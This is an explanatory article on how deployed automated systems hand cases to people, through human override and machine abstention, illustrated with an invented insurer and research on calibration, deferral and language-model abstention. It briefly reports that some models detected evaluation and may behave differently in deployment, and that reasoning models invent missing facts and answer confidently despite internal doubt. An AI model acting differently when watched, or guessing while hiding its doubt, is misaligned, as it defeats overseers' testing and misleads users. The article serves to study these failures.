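# Human override and machine abstention in the oversight of deployed automated systems

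## What override and abstention are

Human override and machine abstention are the two ways a case passes from an automated system to a person once an organisation has put the system to use. Insurers use such systems to check claims, hospitals to read scans, and banks to screen loan applicants. Because the systems make mistakes, the organisations keep people who can take over cases. In an abstention, the system starts the handover by leaving the case undecided or pausing to request input. In an override, a person starts it by reversing, changing or stopping what the system has produced or is doing.

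The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. It employs or appoints the reviewers, who decide the cases the system passes to them or can override its decisions. Often the same people do both. An abstention is a deferral when the case goes to a particular person or group for decision. For example, a claims system that requests a missing receipt from the customer has abstained without deferring.

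Users can interrupt Claude Code, a program from the AI developer Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer, and the program can also stop on its own to consult them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the reasons for both, based on samples of 500,000 human interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The program's most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). In 13% of cases the request was vague, and in 12% the program lacked a password or some other access. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the program was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). In at least 19% of interruptions, however, the user already had enough help, wanted to do the next step by hand, or had changed the requirements. A user may therefore override a system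 that has made no error, and a system may abstain for reasons other than doubt about its answer. The percentages are rough because Claude classified the reasons and privacy constraints kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand.

Human interruptions and the program's own stops both become more common as tasks get harder, but the program's stops increase faster. On the most complex tasks, it asks for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some grasp of its own uncertainty, but concedes that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. Counts of stops cannot show whether the model makes these mistakes.

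### One case, from arrival to adjustment

A hypothetical insurer uses a model to check 10,000 claims a day and mark each one payable or not payable. The model gives each answer a confidence score, and the insurer sorts the claims into three groups by that score.

| Confidence group (invented figures) | Claims a day | Error rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7,000 | 1% | 70 |
| Middle | 2,000 | 8% | 160 |
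| Low | 1,000 | 27% | 270 |
| All | 10,000 | 5% | 500 |

A real insurer would not know the two right-hand columns.

When a claim for water damage arrives, the model either answers it or abstains, according to a rule the insurer has set, usually a confidence threshold. Suppose it abstains on the low group. The system then decides 9,000 of the 10,000 claims itself, a coverage of 90%, and gets 230 of them wrong, a selective risk (the error rate among the cases the system decides itself) of about 2.6%. If the water-damage claim falls in the low group, a claims handler decides it. If it falls in either of the other groups, the model's answer stands unless a reviewer looks at it and overrides it. In both cases, the insurer pays or refuses the claim based on the final decision.

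The insurer then logs the model's answer and score, who reviewed the claim, what that person decided, and why. With a few weeks of these records, it can move the threshold, retrain the model, or change what reviewers see on their screens.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop, in which overseers monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. The framework, which came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, runs this loop on several layers at once. In the paper's radiology example, an AI tool looks for bleeding in head scans. On the real-time layer, a radiologist spots a false finding and changes that patient's report. On the systemic layer, someone watches for patterns across many patients and may have the tool recalibrated or retrained. A compliance layer enforces legal and contractual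 duties. At the invented insurer, the handler who reverses one refusal works on the real-time layer. The manager who moves the threshold works on the systemic layer and relies entirely on a month of logs to do so.

The framework also names three ways for oversight to be effective, each more demanding than the one before. In a handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence; the system can start one by abstaining. Error detection means finding inadequate outputs and deciding whether to override them. Synergy means that the person and system together do better than either alone, which requires the reviewer to catch wrong outputs and leave right ones unchanged. Gaube and colleagues tried their template for documenting oversight on four uses (hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis). It revealed unclear responsibilities, for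 instance between two overseers in the hiring case. The researchers did not measure whether fewer errors got through afterwards.

### Before, during and after the action

In a talk included in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the record of that seminar by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, Anne Lauber-Rönsberg of TU Dresden separates four ways a person can step in: approving an output, monitoring with the option to intervene, correcting or stopping the system while it operates, and examining an output after somebody contests it. For override and abstention, the useful division is into approval before an action, intervention during it and reversal afterwards.

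Under approval, the system acts only after a person agrees. Claude Code works this way by default, asking before it runs a command or modifies a file. By the definitions above, each such pause is an abstention, and a refusal by the user is an override. But when a fixed rule forces a pause before every action, the pauses don't show which actions are doubtful, and people tire of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention over time to what they approve.

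As users gain experience, they seem to shift from approving actions to intervening when needed. According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the program run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rises to over 40%. Over a similar span of experience, the share of turns that users interrupt rises from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the program and have learned when to step in. That is plausible, but the figures don't measure how many harmful actions users missed.

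Override by reversal works only if the action can still be undone. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions its models take through its public API are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of all actions taken through the API are software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo, so the figure is a poor guide to other fields. The hypothetical insurer can reopen a refused claim, but the claimant will have gone without the money in the meantime.

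### Monitoring as signal detection

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring means continually comparing what the system does with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. Intervention means acting when monitoring reveals a risk. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) counts changing the system's inputs and delegating the intervention to someone else as forms of intervention, in addition to rejecting an answer.

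Monitoring and intervention can each fail separately. To monitor a system, the reviewer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the reviewer needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action must be feasible with the time and resources available. A claims handler is not a safeguard if they can see that a refusal is wrong but have no right to change it, or if they have full rights but their screen shows the model's verdict without the claimant's documents.

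*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes treating the search for errors as a signal detection problem. Signal detection theory describes how people make decisions from noisy evidence. Here, each output is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either overrides it or lets it stand.

| | Reviewer overrides | Reviewer lets it stand |
|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | Hit | Miss |
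| Output is right | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

A miss becomes an escaped error once the wrong output takes effect. The detection rate, s, is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override, and the false override rate, f, is the share of right outputs that they override. The override rate is the share of all outputs shown to reviewers that they override, so it includes both hits and false alarms.

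The theory separates sensitivity from response bias, which a plain accuracy score combines. Every output gives the reviewer some evidence that it may be wrong. Wrong outputs give more of this evidence on average than correct ones, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity is how far apart the ranges are for a given reviewer, and response bias is how much evidence that reviewer needs before overriding. If the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width, sensitivity is d′ = z(s) − z(f), where z converts a proportion into a distance in standard deviations.

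Two invented reviewers, Anna and Ben, show the difference. Each checks the 2,000 middle-group claims, of which 160 have wrong answers and 1,840 have right ones. Anna overrides readily, with s = 84% and f = 16%, which gives about 134 hits, 26 misses and 294 false alarms. Ben overrides reluctantly, with s = 50% and f = 2.3%, which gives 80 hits, 80 misses and about 42 false alarms. Both have a d′ of about 2, so they are equally good at telling wrong answers from right ones and differ only in where they set the bar for overriding. Telling Ben to be stricter could produce 54 more hits, but also some 250 more false alarms. To get more hits without more false alarms, the insurer has to raise sensitivity, for example by putting the document that the model misread next to its answer. Although Anna is fairly good at spotting wrong answers, her false alarms outnumber her hits by more than two to one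 because right answers are so much more common.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, would mean a higher bar here. It may also lower sensitivity if the reviewer no longer opens the file. The scheme also assumes agreement on what counts as "wrong". That is simple enough for a misread invoice, but Langer and colleagues point out that someone must choose a standard of fairness before outputs can be judged unfair.

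Under the rule above, abstention passes to handlers 270 claims that the model would have got wrong, though the handlers make mistakes of their own. It doesn't catch the other 230 wrong answers, to which the model gave middling or high scores. Only an override can stop those, and only if a reviewer checks the answer and notices the error. Neither abstention nor override catches a confident wrong answer that also looks right to a person. There may be many of these, because the model's errors and the reviewer's are unlikely to be independent. For example, a repair bill forged well enough to cause a model error could easily deceive the handler too.

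### Why one test before release is not enough

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, gives several reasons for an insurer to keep measuring all this after launch and not leave the settings alone. Tests before release mostly take place in controlled conditions that leave out the variety of real use. Many AI systems can respond differently to the same input at different times. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in deployment.

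Drift is a change in the cases, the system or the reviewers after launch. A storm season might bring the invented insurer a kind of claim that the model has rarely processed, or the vendor might release an update. Participants in NIST's workshops complained about the effort of keeping up with vendors' rapid releases. Reviewers drift when they get tired, lose practice at deciding cases unaided, or have too many cases because a rollout outpaced hiring.

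Drift is often hard to spot because the true answer for a case can arrive late or never. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) provides a notation for this delay. At time t the system receives an input and returns a prediction or an abstention. The true answer becomes available at time o_t, which may be t, any later time, or infinity if it never arrives. By time t the deployer can learn only from the earlier cases i for which o_i ≤ t.

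Cases whose outcomes become known are seldom a fair sample. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, point to card fraud, where confirmation can take weeks, and to lending and medical screening, where the outcome is known only for people the model accepted. Nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The invented insurer learns of a wrongful refusal if the claimant complains, but it may never learn of a wrongful payment.

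Checks that don't use true answers are a weak substitute for those that do. Performance monitoring mostly compares outputs with true answers, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and practice. Other methods detect shifts in the data without true answers, but those shifts may not affect performance. In the simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's precision (the share of its positive calls that are right) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no monitor working without true answers gave a reliable warning. Because 22 features were tested at every step, some alerts occurred by chance before any drift had begun. A monitor that used true answers raised an alert soon after the decline started if the answers arrived immediately, but several steps late (a step was about 1.7 days) if they took a week. With delays of months or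 years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it never raised an alert within the simulated period.

A change in the figures can also mislead. Prati and de Faria stress that accuracy and precision change when the mix of cases changes, even if the model judges each kind of case exactly as before. But measures taken separately within the right and the wrong class can stay the same. The same goes for reviewers. If the error rate in the invented middle group doubled to 16%, the share of Anna's overrides that were justified would rise from 31% to 50%, with no change in her s or f. Prati and de Faria also tested a statistical correction for late answers. It recovered some measures in some real datasets and only partly recovered others.

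The deployer therefore has to find some of the correct answers itself. It can fully re-examine a random sample of decided cases, or test the reviewers by mixing in seeded cases, whose answers it already knows. This is slow when errors are rare. If the invented insurer rechecks 200 of its high-confidence claims a day, it will find about two wrong answers daily, and it will need roughly two weeks of checks to reliably detect a rise in the error rate from 1% to 1.5%.

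## Setting the rule for when the system abstains

Setting an abstention rule means weighing the cost of reviews against the cost of wrong answers. The invented insurer lets its model decide claims in the high and middle confidence groups and sends the low group to claims handlers. To check whether this cutoff is right, suppose a review costs 10 and a wrong answer costs 100, in any currency, and handlers never make mistakes.

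### Chow's rule

Let p be the probability that the model's answer to a particular claim is wrong. If the insurer lets the answer stand, it loses 100 × p on average. If it defers the claim, it loses 10. Deferring is cheaper when 100 × p is more than 10, which means when p is above 0.1. With a review cost c and an error cost L, the system should abstain when

p > c / L

The decision on one claim doesn't change the cost of the others, so choosing the cheaper option for each claim gives the lowest total cost. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states this result as a theorem that also covers other measures of loss. Under the theorem, the best rule is to abstain when the expected loss on a case is at least the cost of abstaining.

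The rule is named after C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) weighted errors, rejections and correct readings by how undesirable each was, and in 1970 he derived the general trade-off between errors and rejections.

The insurer's threshold is an error probability of 10%. Only the low group, at 27%, lies above it.

| Groups deferred (invented figures) | Coverage | Wrong answers left | Selective risk | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total a day |
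|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 500 | 5% | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Low | 90% | 230 | 2.6% | 23,000 | 10,000 | 33,000 |
| Low and middle | 70% | 70 | 1% | 7,000 | 30,000 | 37,000 |
| All | 0% | 0 | – | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Deferring the middle group too would prevent another 160 errors, saving 16,000, but the extra reviews would cost 20,000. It would be worthwhile if a review cost less than 8 or an error more than 125. Deferral costs more when handlers make mistakes or have a backlog, which raises the threshold.

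For a system with two possible answers, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule in terms of the probability of one of them. At the insurer's prices, the model should pay a claim when the probability that it is payable is above 90%, refuse it when that probability is below 10%, and abstain in between. The model doesn't need exact probabilities, because a claim at 92% is treated the same as one at 99%. It only needs to put each claim on the correct side of the two thresholds. The likelier of two answers can't be more than 50% likely to be wrong, so if a review costs more than half as much as an error, the model should never abstain.

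The two kinds of error rarely cost the same. Suppose instead that a wrongful refusal costs 200 and a wrongful payment costs 50. The model should refuse only if the chance that the claim is payable is below 10/200, or 5%. It should pay only if the chance that the claim is not payable is below 10/50, or 20%. Claims with between a 5% and 80% chance of being payable go to a handler, so the review band is no longer centred on 50%.

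Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, study this arrangement of two cut-offs when the deployer has a fixed number of reviews and no price for them. If all errors count the same, reviewing a case that has probability p of being payable prevents an average of p or 1 − p errors, whichever is smaller. A limited number of reviews therefore prevents the most errors when used on the cases closest to 50%. In their simulations of 10,000 cases, the number of correctly identified positive cases rose as the lower cut-off fell, but barely changed with the upper one. This seems to follow from their definitions rather than from the shape of the score distributions, to which Muric and Minton attribute it. They assume a faultless reviewer, so every positive case above the lower cut-off is labelled correctly, whether the system or the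 reviewer decides it. A deployer that maximised this count alone would mark every claim payable. The sensible target, which they offer in a footnote, is the number of all correct decisions, including refusals.

### The risk-coverage curve

The table also contains three points of a risk-coverage curve, which shows the selective risk at each level of coverage. The risk is 1% at 70% coverage, 2.6% at 90% and 5% at 100%. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses this curve to describe the full performance of a system that can abstain. Moving the threshold moves the system along the curve, and a better confidence score lowers the whole curve.

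Choosing a point on the curve also requires prices, which the curve doesn't include. At the insurer's prices, 90% coverage is the cheapest option in the table. A hospital with the same curve but far costlier errors would choose a lower coverage.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with an ideal that ranks every right answer above every wrong one, which gives the lowest curve possible for a model's accuracy. A model with 95% accuracy and this ideal ranking could decide 95% of its cases without error. The insurer would then defer only the 500 claims that the model gets wrong, at a cost of 5,000 a day. It actually pays 33,000 because the model's confidence scores mix right and wrong answers. Rabanser and Papernot call the shortfall in accuracy from the ideal at a given coverage the selective classification gap.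 For the insurer, it is 2.6 percentage points at 90% coverage.

### Calibration

Chow's rule requires the true probability of an error, which is usually unknown in real problems, as *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out. A deployer has only the model's estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimates are inaccurate, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer.

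A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. Suppose the insurer's model is overconfident and reports 93% confidence for the low group, where it is right only 73% of the time. If the model abstains only below 90% confidence, it would then defer nothing, and the insurer's daily cost would go back up to 50,000.

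To measure calibration, an analyst sorts checked answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If the error is large, the analyst can fit a correction that maps each confidence score to the share of answers observed to be right at that score.

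Calibration alone doesn't make a system good at abstaining. A model that gives 95% confidence to every claim and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores offer no way to tell which claims to defer. Similarly, Rabanser and Papernot point out that a correction that changes the scores but not their order has no effect on which cases the system decides at any given coverage, so the risk-coverage curve stays the same.

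They conclude that such corrections do little for selective classification, and it is true that the corrections barely change the curve. But they matter a great deal to a deployer that sets its threshold by cost, because they determine where on the curve the system operates. At the overconfident insurer, the correction would be worth 17,000 a day. Some corrections can also make the ranking worse. Histogram binning gives every case in a wide band the same score, so the system can only choose among those cases at random.

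### What keeps real systems from the ideal

Rabanser and Papernot show that the gap is at most the sum of five terms. The first is irreducible error, since two claims can have identical paperwork even though only one is honest. The second arises if the model is too simple to capture the patterns in the data, and the third if the confidence score ranks cases badly. The fourth is sampling error, because the deployer estimates the threshold from a limited number of checked cases. This error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. The fifth covers imperfect training and any difference between the training data and later cases.

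The ranking term bears most directly on an abstention rule. Suppose half of the insurer's middle group has an error rate of 4% and the other half 12%, but both halves get the same scores. The insurer sees an overall error rate of 8% and defers none of the claims. If the scores separated the halves, the insurer could defer the 1,000 worse claims, prevent 120 errors and cut the daily cost from 33,000 to 31,000.

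Rabanser and Papernot trained three image-recognition networks of different sizes and compared several ways of scoring confidence to see which improved the ranking. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides the network's raw outputs by a constant, consistently improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five independently trained networks narrowed the gap most. Averaging moves cases on which the five disagree down the ranking, which rescaling a single network's score cannot do.

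They also suggest a test in which a deployer uses its own checked cases to train a second model to predict which of the first model's answers are wrong. If the second model predicts errors better than the first model's confidence score does, the ranking has room to improve. The five terms are less useful as an exact diagnosis because they interact. For instance, a larger network often improves both the answers and the ranking. Most of the experiments also used images or synthetic data, and the theory treats all errors as equally serious, which the insurer's errors may not be.

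### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Chow's rule is hard to apply when nobody can quantify the harm of an error. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an automated driving system that hands control back to the driver. They propose fixing a maximum error rate and accepting whatever coverage results. Their procedure takes a trained model, a sample of cases with known answers, a target for the selective risk and a small acceptable probability, δ, of missing that target.

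1. Sort the sample by confidence and take the score of a case in the middle as the candidate threshold.
2. Count the errors among the sample cases at or above the threshold.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. This is the rate at which so few errors would turn up with a probability of only δ, divided by the number of thresholds to be tried.
4. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more cases. If not, raise it. Repeat, halving the search range each time.

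The division in step 3 is necessary because a search through many thresholds will sooner or later find one that looks good by luck.

Geifman and El-Yaniv set δ at 0.1%. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they guaranteed an error rate of at most 2% at almost 60% coverage, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses. When only the first guess counted, coverage at the same 2% target was about 26%. On CIFAR-10, a much easier set with ten kinds of object, coverage was 79% at a guaranteed error rate of 1%. In all these tests, the error rate on new pictures stayed below the bound.

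Guaranteeing that risk is below a target takes many checked cases when the target is close to the true rate. The insurer's selective risk at 90% coverage is about 2.6%. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 3%, even at one fixed threshold, the insurer would have to recheck roughly 4,000 of the claims the model decided. At 200 a day, that would take 20 working days, and the mix of claims may change during that time.

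Conformal prediction is another family of methods with a guarantee. The system returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency, say 98%. To set the cut-off for inclusion, the analyst takes a sample of cases with known answers and scores how badly the right answer fits the model's prediction in each. The cut-off is the score that about 98% of these cases don't exceed. For a new claim, the set includes every answer whose score is within the cut-off. If the set contains only "payable", the system pays, and if it contains both answers, the system abstains.

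The 98% applies to all cases together, so the error rate among the claims the system decides can exceed 2%. Suppose the model returns both answers for 4,000 of the insurer's 10,000 daily claims. Those sets always contain the right answer, so all the misses, up to 200 a day, fall among the other 6,000 claims, where the error rate can reach 3.3%. An insurer that cares about the error rate among the claims its system decides should set a target for that rate directly, as Geifman and El-Yaniv do.

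Both kinds of guarantee depend on future cases resembling the sample. Geifman and El-Yaniv assume that all cases come independently from one fixed distribution, and conformal methods need a slightly weaker assumption. Both assumptions fail when a storm season brings unfamiliar claims, and the procedures do not detect the failure.

Rabanser and Papernot tested abstention on images that differed from the training data. They used photographs corrupted with increasing severity and, for a cancer-detection model, tissue images from a different hospital. The more the images differed, the further accuracy fell below the ideal for a given share of cases answered. The systems made more errors with high confidence, so abstention no longer left them with mainly easy cases. A deployer therefore has to recheck its threshold against recent cases whose correct answers are known, but those answers can come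 late or never.

### Groups that lose from abstention

An overall guarantee also does not cover how errors are distributed across groups of people. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, used five image and text datasets to test standard models known to rely on shortcuts, such as judging hair colour partly by gender. They divided each dataset into groups by the right answer and the shortcut feature, then lowered coverage step by step.

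Average accuracy rose on all five collections as the model abstained more, but the group with the lowest accuracy at full coverage improved less or got worse. In MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, lowering coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. On three collections, the worst group's accuracy moved up and down with no clear gain. On CelebA, which contains photographs of faces, it fell.

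In one chest X-ray task, the model had to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead. Patients who have the fluid but no tube yet most need a diagnosis, and the shortcut gives a wrong answer with high confidence for them. Abstention removes the cases with the lowest confidence, so if a group's right answers have low confidence and its wrong answers have high confidence, abstention removes mostly right answers.

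The same could happen at the invented insurer. Say 1,000 of the daily claims come with handwritten receipts, and the model gets 200 of them wrong. Of the wrong answers, 150 have high or middle scores and 50 have low scores. Of the 800 right answers, 300 have low scores. When the insurer defers the low group, the model decides 650 of the handwritten claims and gets 150 wrong. The error rate for these claimants rises from 20% to 23%, while the overall rate falls from 5% to 2.6%.

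Jones and colleagues measured only the cases that the model decided. The final outcome for a group also depends on the people who take the deferred cases, and in the example they would see 35% of the handwritten claims but only 7% of the rest. The extra human review may help people who file handwritten claims or merely delay their money. In the experiments, it helped to train the models to reach similar accuracy in every group before adding any abstention, and abstaining more then raised accuracy in each group. This training method requires group labels, however, which many deployers don't have or may not be allowed to collect. The insurer could at least easily calculate coverage and selective risk separately for each kind of claim it can identify.

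### Language models

The deployer of a claims classifier sets a threshold on its score to determine when it abstains. A language model can abstain by writing "I don't know", but whether it does so depends partly on how its developers trained and tested it.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual tests reward guessing, because most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with probability q of being right earns q points on average, never less than the zero for abstaining, so a model tuned to score well on such tests should always answer. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. Under Chow's rule, scoring an abstention the same as an error sets the threshold for abstaining at an error probability of 100%.

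Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. With t = 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points. "I don't know" then scores 1 point less than a right answer and an error scores 10 less, the same ratio as the insurer's 10 and 100, so a model should again abstain when its chance of error is above 10%.

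The arithmetic is sound, but it concerns incentives. Kalai and colleagues ran no experiment showing that a changed scoring scheme produces a model that abstains better. It is also unclear whether a model will respond to a target in its instructions. In one of their examples, an open model was asked for Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew the date, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

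*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models abstain when they should. It combines 20 datasets that together contain more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer, for example because the question rests on a false premise or leaves out a necessary fact. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog, at a dose per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. A second language model judged whether each response was an abstention. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models' results mean little.

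The 20 models tested abstained on nearly all the unanswerable questions in one dataset and on almost none in another, a set of medical questions with missing information. Versions of Llama with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average.

Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models often invented the missing fact and gave a definite answer, sometimes even though their written reasoning contained doubts. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse. In another series of models, abstention fell after the training stage that rewards only verifiably correct answers. These results fit the argument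 of Kalai and colleagues, but two pairs of models and one series are limited evidence for a general claim.

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at why reasoning models fail to abstain. They gave five open models mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem had no solution. The models did so in 17% to 54% of cases. In the rest, they either made up the missing information or kept reasoning until they ran out of space. On a set of simpler word problems, the range was 31% to 82%. Larger models did better in this study, unlike in AbstentionBench, but the tasks differ, and five small models aren't enough to establish whether abstention improves with size.

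Liu and colleagues then interrupted the models partway through their reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model would otherwise have run out of space, it correctly abstained at some point. They also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to separate answerable from unanswerable problems. By the end of the reasoning, most of these classifiers were right more than 80% of the time. The information needed for abstention was often present in the model but had too little effect on the final answer. When the researchers monitored this signal and prompted the model to abstain once it appeared, correct abstention on the harder set rose to between 61% and 78%, while accuracy on solvable problems changed by less than three percentage points. This method requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model over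 the internet usually don't have.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and measurements of current ones are scarce. *Kierston &amp; KierstonBench* (2026) tested 16 recent models on 32 simulated crime-investigation tasks, on which abstaining scored zero. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 appear to have answered every task. On one group of seven tasks, their average scores were −0.55 and −0.56, so they would have done better by abstaining on all seven. Each model attempted each task only once, so this is weak evidence about abstention in general, but it gives no reason to think newer models have solved the problem.

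The studies of unanswerable questions measure something different from the p in Chow's rule. Nobody can properly decide a claim without an invoice, whereas a claim with complete but confusing papers has a right answer that the model may miss. An ordinary check for missing documents can catch many of the incomplete claims before they reach the model. The insurer still needs a score for the confusing ones. It could ask the model to state its confidence, but Kirichenko and colleagues cite several studies in which stated confidence worked poorly or did not carry over to new tasks. The insurer would have to test any such score on claims it has already checked, as it would with a classifier. An instruction to abstain is also worth adding, because in AbstentionBench a system prompt that described when not to answer increased abstention without many more needless refusals, though many failures remained.

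### Errors made with high confidence

Of the 230 wrong answers that remain when the insurer defers the low group, 70 are in the high-confidence group. No threshold can separate those 70 from the group's 6,930 right answers, because they all have the same scores. A threshold strict enough to stop them would send all 10,000 claims to handlers. Reviewing the high group would cost 70,000 a day and prevent errors that cost 7,000.

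A better-calibrated system would correctly label these answers as 99% reliable and let them through. A better ranking could move some of them down, but not a forged invoice that looks exactly like a genuine one. If such forgeries become common, the error rate in the high-confidence group will rise, but the scores and the number of abstentions may stay the same. At these prices, randomly rechecking high-confidence claims costs more than it saves, but it is how the insurer would find out that the error rate is no longer 1%.

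## Sending abstained cases to people who can decide them

The invented insurer has so far calculated the cost of deferral as if its claims handlers never made mistakes. If they do, the model's doubt about a claim is not enough reason to send it to them. When a handler would get a claim wrong as often as the model, the insurer pays for a review and gains nothing.

Let e be the probability that a handler would get a claim wrong. With p, c and L as before (the model's probability of error, the review cost and the error cost), deferring the claim costs c + L × e on average, compared with L × p for keeping the model's answer. Deferral pays when

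p − e > c / L

Sending a case to a handler lowers the expected cost when the model's error rate exceeds the handler's by more than the review cost divided by the cost of an error. If handlers make no errors, this is Chow's rule. With a review cost of 10 and an error cost of 100, the handlers' error rate must be more than 10 percentage points below the model's. The model is wrong on 27% of the low-confidence group, so sending those cases to handlers is worthwhile only if handlers are wrong on fewer than 17% of them.

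| Handlers' error rate on the low group (invented) | Cost of deferring a claim | Cost of keeping it | Insurer's total a day if it defers the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 27 | 33,000 |
| 10% | 20 | 27 | 43,000 |
| 17% | 27 | 27 | 50,000 |
| 20% | 30 | 27 | 53,000 |

Without any deferral, the insurer's total is 50,000 a day.

An average for the whole group can also mislead. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 low-group claims are for storm damage and 400 are for stolen jewellery. The model gets 25% of the storm claims and 30% of the jewellery claims wrong. Handlers get only 5% of the storm claims wrong, but 30% of the jewellery claims, because they can't inspect the stolen items. Deferring the whole group costs 25,000 a day, compared with 27,000 for keeping it, but deferring only the storm claims costs 21,000. A rule based on the model's uncertainty would defer the jewellery claims first, even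 though the model should keep them.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives a medical example. A model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, so it abstains whenever it suspects one. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model's uncertain answer is better. Similarly, if a doctor's decisions are biased against a group of patients, a less biased model should defer fewer of that group's cases.

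### Learning to defer

Madras and colleagues proposed training the system to make this comparison for each case, a method they called learning to defer. The model sees the case file, while the person may have further information, such as the results of extra medical tests. For each case, the model gives an answer and a value s, which is 1 if it defers and 0 if it doesn't. Training minimises the sum over all cases of

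(1 − s) × loss from the model's answer + s × loss from the person's decision

The deployer can add a fixed penalty for each deferral. Madras and colleagues prove that their method is equivalent to ordinary abstention with a fixed penalty if the person's loss is the same on every case.

Madras and colleagues describe two ways to build such a system. The simpler one keeps an existing model, fits two cut-offs to its score, and defers when the score falls between them. This method cannot distinguish a storm claim from a jewellery claim with the same score. The other trains a network to calculate a probability of deferral from both the case itself and the model's answer, so it can learn which kinds of case the person decides well. Because real decision data were hard to obtain, they tested their method on simulated decision-makers, one accurate, one heavily biased, and one inconsistent on some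 subgroups. They report that learning to defer improved accuracy, fairness or both compared with ordinary abstention.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) starts by counting one error whenever the system answers and is wrong, or defers and the expert (the reviewer) is wrong. The best rule under this count is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. The comparison can also include a penalty for each review, counted against the expert.

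A count of errors is hard to minimise directly, because a small change in the model usually leaves it unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a smooth substitute, which treats "defer" as one more possible answer alongside "payable" and "not payable". The network divides a total of 100% among the three. If q is the share that each receives, y the true answer and m the expert's decision, the loss on a training case is

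−log q(y) − [m = y] × log q(defer)

where [m = y] is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. Every case pushes up the share of the true answer, and cases that the expert got right also push up the share of "defer". Take a claim that is 73% likely to be payable and that a handler would judge correctly 90% of the time. The loss is lowest when the shares are in the ratio 73 : 27 : 90, or about 38% for "payable", 14% for "not payable" and 47% for "defer". The system defers. Charging for the review takes 10 points off the handler's 90%, which still leaves more than 73%.

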